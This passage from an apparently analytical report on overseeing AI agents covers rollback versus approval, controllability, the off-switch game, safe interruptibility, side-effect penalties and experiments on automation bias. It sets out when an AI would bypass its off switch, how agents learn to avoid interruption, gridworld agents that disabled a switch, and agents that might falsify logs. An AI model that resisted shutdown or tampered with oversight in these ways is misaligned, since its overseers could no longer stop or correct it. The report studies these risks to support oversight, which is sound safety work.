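The fourth premise follows from Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight, in which preventing a failure always takes some control. Sometimes a person cannot step in quickly enough to provide that control. For example, a car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to build limits into it.

But Manheim and Homewood write in the same paper that control requires somebody to either define in advance what the system may do or judge it in real time. They cite the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work, in which controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. A medical infusion pump meets these conditions well because its makers can specify safe ranges for dose and flow. An agent told to tidy up customer records has no such range. Its developers can easily enforce "delete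 at most fifty entries an hour", but they cannot enforce "never delete a real customer" if the agent is wrong about who is a real customer. Manheim and Homewood say that some ongoing human oversight is necessary where the limits are incomplete.

This reply weakens the case for preset limits more than the case for rollback. The firm can restore a deleted record if it has a copy, even if nobody predicted why the agent would delete it. Preset limits matter most for actions the firm cannot reverse.

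Design assumptions can also stop being true. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger taking over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the owner starts using the car to transport children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions also depends on someone noticing that it has stopped.

A stop button is equally useless if nobody notices the fault. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, lists sensing, understanding, deciding and acting as what a controller needs. A stop button provides only a way to act. A company that monitors its agent through logs can't sense problems reliably if somebody falsifies the logs, and the essay warns that capable agents might themselves interfere with the systems meant to control them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping logs and backups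 where the agent has no permission to write, but they must then protect that boundary as they would against a human intruder.

Manheim and Homewood conclude that they are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but they caution against treating either control or oversight as sufficient for future autonomous systems that pose risks nobody has identified.

In everyday work, people often oversee AI systems through design. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers who use agents, found that developers start overseeing an agent before they give it a task. They anticipate failures and configure the agent to prevent particular mistakes, then revise its plan with it before it starts. Some of this looks more like good software engineering than oversight. The study describes what developers do but doesn't measure how many errors this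 prevents.

### The safety engineer's order of precedence

Safety engineers conventionally consider measures against a hazard in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through design. If they can't, they change the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices such as guards and automatic cut-offs, then add warnings. Procedures and training come last because they work only if people remember and follow them every time. An approval step is a procedure, so this ordering supports the fifth premise.

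The order doesn't put rollback at the top, however. For an agent that maintains customer records, removing the hazard would mean taking away its permission to delete. The agent could instead mark records as inactive, which would leave them in the database. Rollback helps only after the harm has begun, and only if somebody notices, so it is partly a device and partly a procedure. An engineer who followed the order would restrict the agent's permissions before choosing between an approval step and a restore function.

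The order is also only a rule of thumb for ranking kinds of measure, and a badly tested cut-off can perform worse than an alert operator. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to trust the automation or the pilot. Laux recounts that Airbus chose "hard automation", which can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing chose "soft automation", which the pilot can override. He thinks the Airbus approach is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which seems to give people the final decision.

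### A hundred harmful actions

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an agent attempts 100 harmful actions among many harmless ones. If people have to approve every action and they catch 30 of the harmful ones, the other 70 go ahead.

Suppose instead that nobody approves anything, but that 80 of the harmful actions are reversible and somebody notices 90 percent of those in time. The firm reverses 72, and 28 stand, of which 8 were not noticed in time and 20 are irreversible. If people also review only the irreversible actions beforehand and catch 60 percent of the harmful ones, they stop another 12, and 16 stand. The last row of the table covers a fourth arrangement, in which the firm has rollback and people also approve everything.

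| Arrangement | Stopped beforehand | Reversed afterwards | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Rollback only | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| Rollback, with review of irreversible actions | 12 | 72 | 16 |
| Rollback, with approval of every action | 30 | about 50 | about 20 |

The third arrangement does better than the fourth only on the assumption that reviewers catch 60 percent of harmful actions when they have fewer to look at, compared with 30 percent when they review everything. This is plausible, because if a fifth of the agent's actions are irreversible, the same staff can spend five times as long on each. The narrower review needs a catch rate above 42 percent to beat reviewing everything. The system also has to sort the actions correctly. If it wrongly classed 5 of the 20 harmful irreversible actions as reversible, they would escape review, and 19 harmful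 actions would stand instead of 16.

The general condition for rollback to beat approval is simple. It adds one term to the earlier comparison of the two record-keeping designs: *r*, the share of harmful actions that are reversible. With *c* again the share that people catch at the approval step, and *n* the share of reversible ones that somebody notices in time, approval leaves 1 − *c* standing and rollback leaves 1 − *rn*. Rollback therefore leaves fewer when

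*rn* > *c*.

In the example, *rn* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.30. With the same *r* and *c*, rollback would be better as long as people noticed more than 37.5 percent of the reversible actions in time. If *r* were smaller than *c*, rollback would be worse even if people noticed every one. Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar rough metric for supervision, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation rates.

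The condition assumes that every harmful action does equal harm. Irreversible actions may well do more harm. For example, an agent might publish medical records rather than misfile them. Suppose each irreversible action does *H* times as much harm as a reversible one, and reviewers catch 30 percent of both kinds. Requiring approval for every action then leaves 56 + 14*H* units of harm, and rollback alone leaves 8 + 20*H*. The two are equal at *H* = 8, and approval leaves less harm when *H* is higher. Rollback with review of the irreversible actions leaves 8 + 8*H*, which is less than either alternative for any positive *H*.

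The condition also assumes that reversing an action removes all of its harm, but restoring the Okafor record left some harm in place. With equal harm per action, requiring human approval for every action would beat rollback alone if each reversal left more than about 58 percent of the harm.

### What people may be owed

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Koulu argues that the law relies on human decision-makers to use discretion, give reasons and hear the people affected. Reversing a decision, even quickly, does not provide a hearing. If an agency wrongly stops someone's benefits and restores them a week later, the claimant has her money back but may never have had a chance to explain her situation to anyone.

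An approval step doesn't necessarily provide a human encounter either. An official who clicks through a queue of cases never meets the claimants and may not give them reasons. Koulu observes that courts and agencies already make many routine decisions that involve no real discretion. In her view, discretion and a human encounter become decisive in exceptional cases, where the standard routine does not apply. Her argument therefore supports a proper hearing for some decisions about people more than approval of every output, and it has little bearing on tasks such as an agent renaming files.

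Accountability raises a similar problem. Manheim and Homewood note that the law sometimes requires someone to be answerable, as well as someone to be involved. But the person nearest the system may have had little control over it. Koulu cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in such cases, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

Relying on design moves human judgment to an earlier stage. Laux gives the example of developers who set the fraud score above which a system rejects a credit card payment. They in effect decide which customers' payments will fail, without seeing any individual case. With an agent, someone similarly decides how long backups last and which actions need review. A rule that favours design would have to make someone answerable for those choices, or customers would have nobody to hold responsible when a backup expired too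 soon.

### Redesigning agents to support the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people oversee agents poorly but want developers to design agents around the overseer's needs. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more an agent does, the less its user practises the work, and the harder it becomes to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Users who face repeated approval requests also stop paying close attention. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, also objects to making approval mandatory.

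Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

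They sort their remedies into six groups:

- **Strategic friction:** users record their own view before they see the agent's, or must verify a consequential action before it goes ahead (action gating).
- **Decision design:** the developer specifies what the agent may do without approval (bounded autonomy), groups related actions for review, and has software check whatever requires no judgment.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** the organisation plants known errors and watches for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
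- **Training and exercises:** staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge its output.
- **Workload and scheduling:** staff take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Role design:** the overseer has the right expertise, does not benefit from approving the output, and has no targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

Several of these are design measures in the ordinary sense. Bounded autonomy restricts the agent whether or not the overseer is alert, while action gating on irreversible steps resembles the third arrangement in the table.

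Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight.

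The position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the package as a whole. Some of its evidence of declining skills is self-reported, and one study it cites measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. The remedies also have drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

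In the example of 100 harmful actions, approval alone would beat rollback alone only if their remedies raised the catch rate at the approval step from 30 percent to more than 72 percent. But rollback also depends on people who know the work well enough to notice that something is wrong. If loss of skill reduced the share of reversible actions noticed in time from 90 to 60 percent, rollback alone would leave 52 harmful actions in place instead of 28.

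## Formal models of stopping and reversing a system

The previous section assumed that a stop command stops the agent and that a restore command restores the record. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied when this is true. Their results are certain only within a model, so their value for a real system depends on how well the model's assumptions fit that system.

### Steering a system to any state

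The term "controllability" long predates ISO/IEC's specification and comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and power plants. According to IEEE's *Controllability*, Rudolf Kalman first formalised it in 1960. In his definition, which Gilbert (1963) quotes, a system is controllable if some control action can bring it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. ISO/IEC require only that the system can show its state and carry out instructions, which is far less demanding.

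A cart on a straight rail meets Kalman's definition of controllability because two suitable pushes can bring it from any position and velocity to any other. Its state is a position *p* and a velocity *v*, and its only input is a push *u*. At each step, *p* becomes *p* + *v*, and *v* becomes *v* + *u*. To move a resting cart five metres and leave it at rest, an operator pushes with 5 and then with −5. The cart can't necessarily stay where it arrives, though, because if it is still moving when it reaches the five-metre mark, it rolls past.

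For linear systems, engineers can check this without trying any pushes. In such a system, fixed matrices *A* and *B* determine how the current state and the input change the state. With *n* state variables, the system is controllable if and only if the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*]

has rank *n*, which means that the inputs can move the state in *n* independent directions. For the cart, *B* is (0, 1) and *AB* is (1, 1), so the rank is 2, as required. If the state also included the position of a second cart that no push can reach, the rank would still be 2, but the test would require 3.

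The rank test assumes that the engineer knows *A* and *B* and that the input can take any value. *Classical controllability*, a textbook section, gives an example with limited inputs. The state is a single number, and the input sets how fast it rises, from 0 to 1 per second. The system would pass the rank test if its inputs were unlimited, but within these limits no input can bring the state from 1 back to 0. Similarly, no restore function can lower the number of letters a firm has sent.

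Analyzing controllability also requires a model of the system, which can be hard to obtain. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that a linear system's input-output relation determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable (its state shows up in the outputs). An inspector who can only send commands and read the results could therefore miss the rest.

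Nobody can write down a usable *A* and *B* for a large language model, so researchers have adapted the definition of controllability. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it with near certainty. Such a model would also produce any harmful sentence for a user who found the right prompt, so this kind of controllability can make a system less safe.

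Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate controllability from samples and treat the model as a black box. A tester sends it randomly chosen inputs, measures some feature of the output, such as its length, and sorts the results into *N* bins. To be confident with probability 1 − *δ* of having seen every bin that these inputs reach with a probability of at least *p*, the tester needs

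*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

samples. For ten bins, with *p* and *δ* both at 5 percent, 104 samples are enough. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works inside, but it covers only outcomes at least as common as *p*. If one dialogue in a thousand led an agent to delete a database, 104 samples would have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a dialogue. When Cheng and colleagues tested language and image models, they found them seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and the results varied a lot with the model and the task.

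### The off-switch game

A cart does not interfere with the operator's pushes. An AI agent might, because an agent that has been switched off cannot complete its task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI system would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*. The robot's goal is to maximise *U*, but it has only a probability distribution over what *U* might be. It moves first and has three options:

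- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than the alternatives. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a robot that is more confident in its action.

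| Chance of +10 / −20 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |

In the second row, the robot no longer has an incentive to defer to the erring person, because acting yields 7 and deferring yields 6.8. A robot that maximises expected value would bypass the switch. It would defer only if the person erred less than about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent in the first row.

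Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* proceed. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the robot also gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The person's decision then carries information about *U*, and free information cannot lower the expected value of a good decision-maker's choice. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options. A robot that is certain of *U* has no incentive to defer to anyone who might err. For some overseers that seems right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

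They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the rate at which the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the incentive only if the person's decisions track the action's value.

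The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In the second row of the table, correct vetoes prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6, while wrong vetoes forgo an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less when more is at stake. Under their formula, a person who blocks a +10 action one time in five lets a −20 action through only one time in 17. Deferring then yields about 7.08, just enough to preserve the incentive to defer.

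Automation bias, which leads reviewers to approve too readily, makes the off switch in this model less useful but need not make the robot resist it. Suppose the reviewer never blocks a good action but lets 70 percent of bad ones through, like the weak reviewers in the earlier example of 100 harmful actions. Deferring then yields 9 − 1.4 = 7.6, so the robot would still defer, although most of its harmful actions would go ahead.

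Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Their model covers a single decision, and the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's response. If it could learn about *U* elsewhere, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

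Later work has concentrated on the assumption that the person is rational, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also questions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the person's values from it. The paper shows that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's values. Uncertainty is not sufficient in the original game, since the robot in the second row of the table is uncertain but does not leave the switch alone.

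An AI system that is stoppable only because of its incentives may no longer be stoppable if it becomes more confident or its overseer becomes less reliable. A functional test of the stop button would probably not reveal either change. A firm depends much less on the system's incentives if it can revoke the system's database password from a separate machine and the system cannot get around the block.

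### Learning from interruptions

An agent may learn to avoid situations in which people shut it down, even if it has no plan to avoid its off switch. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only wanted to protect the robot from the rain, but the shutdowns have in effect changed its task.

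Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, during which it follows a policy that its designers have chosen, such as stopping all movement. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

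- **Q-learning:** the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* action in the next state.
- **Sarsa:** the reward plus γ times the value of the action the agent *actually takes* in the next state.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Suppose an operator forces a robot to shut down after it goes outside. Q-learning still values going outside by what the robot could have done there. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its estimates, so it learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed.

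The proofs for these algorithms assume that interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, so the probability that a stop signal takes effect can approach 1 only gradually. They also assume that the number of states is finite and that the agent can reach every state from every other. This last assumption excludes permanent damage, the case in which people most need a stop function. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but no computer could run that agent.

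"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible, so that the agent does not learn to prevent or seek interruption. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, so the paper's results for other learning methods do not automatically carry over to current AI agents. The results also do not guarantee that a stop signal reaches the agent.

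Scheduled interruptions raise a further problem. If an operator stops an agent at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should finish or secure its work beforehand. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare and might be halfway through merging two customer records when the operator stops it. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

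### A penalty for closing off options

Researchers have also tried to build a preference for recoverable actions into the agent itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when an action makes other states harder to reach. The agent receives *r* − β*d*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the side effects, and β sets how much they count. Their measure, relative reachability, is

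*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all states *x* in the set *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. In the simplest version, when the environment is predictable, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach *x* at all and 0 if it can't.

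A database with two records, each either present or deleted, has four possible states. From the baseline, with both records present, the agent can reach all four. If it deletes one record and has no way to restore it, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, and the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. With a working restore function, the penalty is 0 in both cases. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 for losing one record or both, so after the first loss the agent would have no reason to spare the second.

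The penalty discourages irreversible actions without prohibiting them. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to break eggs if someone asks for an omelette, but to walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few seconds. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, but the time saved is too small a benefit to do so.

Choosing the baseline proved difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. The best general solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, including the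 delayed effects of both.

In another gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it would have been stuck permanently. The cruder measure failed with every baseline. These results are proofs of concept obtained under favourable conditions. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty and gridworld, using a performance score that the agent could not see, and supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

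A penalty for irreversible change also doesn't ensure that people can stop the agent. In a gridworld with an off switch, agents disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability that used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses of reachability. This was probably because disabling the switch kept more states within reach than being switched off would have. Agents left the switch alone under versions that penalised any difference in reachability, including gains, but these versions can also hinder desirable changes.

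The exact calculation is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares all pairs of states. Twenty records, each either present or deleted, have more than a million possible states and about a trillion pairs. The formula also weights all states equally, so losing a current customer's record counts as much as losing a duplicate. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states and learning weights from people. For a deployed agent, developers can instead sort types of action by how reversible they are, which is cruder but doesn't require a list of states.

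### The claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, but researchers are working on the control problem even though nobody has proved that a solution exists. He concludes that people can at best hope to make AI safer, never 100 percent safe, and he considers that insufficient when a mistake could end humanity.

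Yampolskiy's claim concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that a solution for this case would also cover easier ones. But even a proof that nobody could control such a system would not show that a firm can't control an agent that maintains its customer records. He accepts that some simple systems, such as a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully controllable. He also reports general agreement that shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence, which would need to be designed not to want to cause harm. The off-switch game is a small model of this design approach, and it shows that the approach works only under certain conditions.

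The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled does not show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes an objection from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone might think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy agrees that the problem deserves detailed study before anyone accepts such a limit, but believes his arguments support the limit. Full control is the wrong standard for most rules about AI agents. A firm can reasonably choose rollback with a narrow review even though some harmful actions will still get through.

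### The person and the system as one loop

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that judging an AI system's outputs requires considering what people do in response. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The instruction was harmless in itself, but the chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl.

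Formal models of stopping and reversing a system borrow their method from control engineering, where an action can be unsafe long before anything goes wrong. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a traffic jam and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop. If the car first hands control to a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs 120 metres. At 100 metres from the jam, automatic braking is still safe, but handing control to the driver is not, even if the controls work perfectly.

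Bajcsy and Fisac model human-AI interaction as a game between the AI system and an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst human behaviour that the designers consider possible. A situation is safe if the system has some strategy that avoids failure whatever the opponent does. They propose a safety filter with three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid disaster. A monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the action that the system is about to take. If it would not, an intervention scheme replaces the action; otherwise, the system carries on with its task.

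Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a system with a safety filter, if it starts in a safe situation, will never enter a state that it classes as a failure. The proof assumes that the filter's monitor predicts correctly and that people stay within the range of behaviour the designers allowed for. It also covers only failures that the system can recognise, and they note that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm that a racist remark causes. When they wrote, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems such as vehicles and robots, and the chatbot version was a proposal.

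The approach makes the reviewer's weaknesses part of the system's design. For the agent that maintains customer records, the designers could include "the clerk approves everything" in the range of possible behaviour. The filter would then have to hold back any deletion that the firm couldn't reverse, whatever the clerk clicked. If they assumed instead that the clerk always spots a false duplicate, the agent could work with fewer restrictions, but the guarantee would no longer apply once the clerk missed one. If their assumption was too pessimistic, the filter would block many harmless actions. To choose a sensible range, designers need data on how often reviewers miss errors and how quickly they can take over.

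## Experiments with people who review AI output or take back control

In some controlled experiments, people review AI output that contains known errors, and researchers count how many the reviewers catch. In others, people let a machine do a task and then have to take over at short notice. Many of these takeover experiments concern driving, where engineers express controllability as the share of drivers who succeed.

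### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI system, 50 of which are wrong. She objects to 60 percent of the wrong ones (her hit rate) and 5 percent of the correct ones (her false-alarm rate). She catches 30 errors, misses 20 and raises about 48 false alarms, so only 30 of her 78 objections, or 38 percent, are right. An output she objects to is still nearly eight times as likely to be wrong as an average one, though her employer might see the 38 percent and think she is bad at the job.

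A reviewer can raise her hit rate just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory therefore separates skill from caution. It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious an output must look before she objects. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

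*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The clerk's *d*′ is about 1.9 and her *c* about 0.7. If her employer told her to be more suspicious, she might lower *c* to 0 without getting any better at telling right from wrong. She would then catch 83 percent of the errors, or 41, but would also object to 163 correct outputs, and only a fifth of her objections would be right.

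*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that language models acting as overseers rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work when they also saw a detailed record of the steps behind it. Their ability to tell correct work from incorrect work (*d*′) hardly changed. Some models showed no such shift toward rejection, and people may react differently.

### Automation bias in earlier experiments

Green describes two forms of automation bias: omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In one of the experiments behind this distinction, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded to 59 percent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an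 aid responded to 97 percent of the same events.

Expertise reduces reviewers' tendency to follow incorrect AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology* and cited in the EDPS paper, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

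According to Green, the usual remedies helped little. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in another, people detected fewer of a model's errors when they could see how it worked. Practice may not help either. In an experiment described in the opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, people used an algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked, but still did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

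Most of these experiments predate AI agents and tested people who received a single prediction or alert. They show that automation bias is common, but their error rates do not apply to people who supervise an agent through a long task.

### When a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

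The average hides a large difference between two situations. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that used the same experimental design and the same AI accuracy for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
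|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Human involvement added four errors per hundred cases in the hotel task and removed 17 in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whether to trust the AI or themselves. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

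If this pattern holds, a human check will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI systems outperform people at more tasks. But the effect sizes varied widely, and accuracy figures usually count all errors equally. A reviewer who rejects several good outputs and stops one disastrous one lowers accuracy but may still be worth having. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their combined results showed a gain that was not statistically significant.

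One of the clearest successes comes from a 2020 field study that Green mentions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm's risk scores to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, so Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare how staff treated wrong and correct ones. The staff overrode many of the wrong scores. They also had information about each family that did not come from the score, so they could notice when the two did not fit, whereas a clerk who sees only the agent's proposal has no second source to check it against.

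### Professionals who disagree with the system

Frequent disagreement with an AI does not show that human oversight works, as an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre illustrates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game about repaying money, so the researchers knew how each had performed. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they had chosen.

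A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they often followed neither. Even when the grades differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

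Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory system still changed whom they chose, so their frequent disagreement did not prevent discrimination.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A stop or restore function would not provide that guidance. The experiment measured bias across many choices, so it cannot show how often a professional would catch a single plainly wrong output.

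### Approving an agent's actions

An agent's request can look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

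They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 used screens with increasing amounts of help:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| The user's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 |
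| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 |

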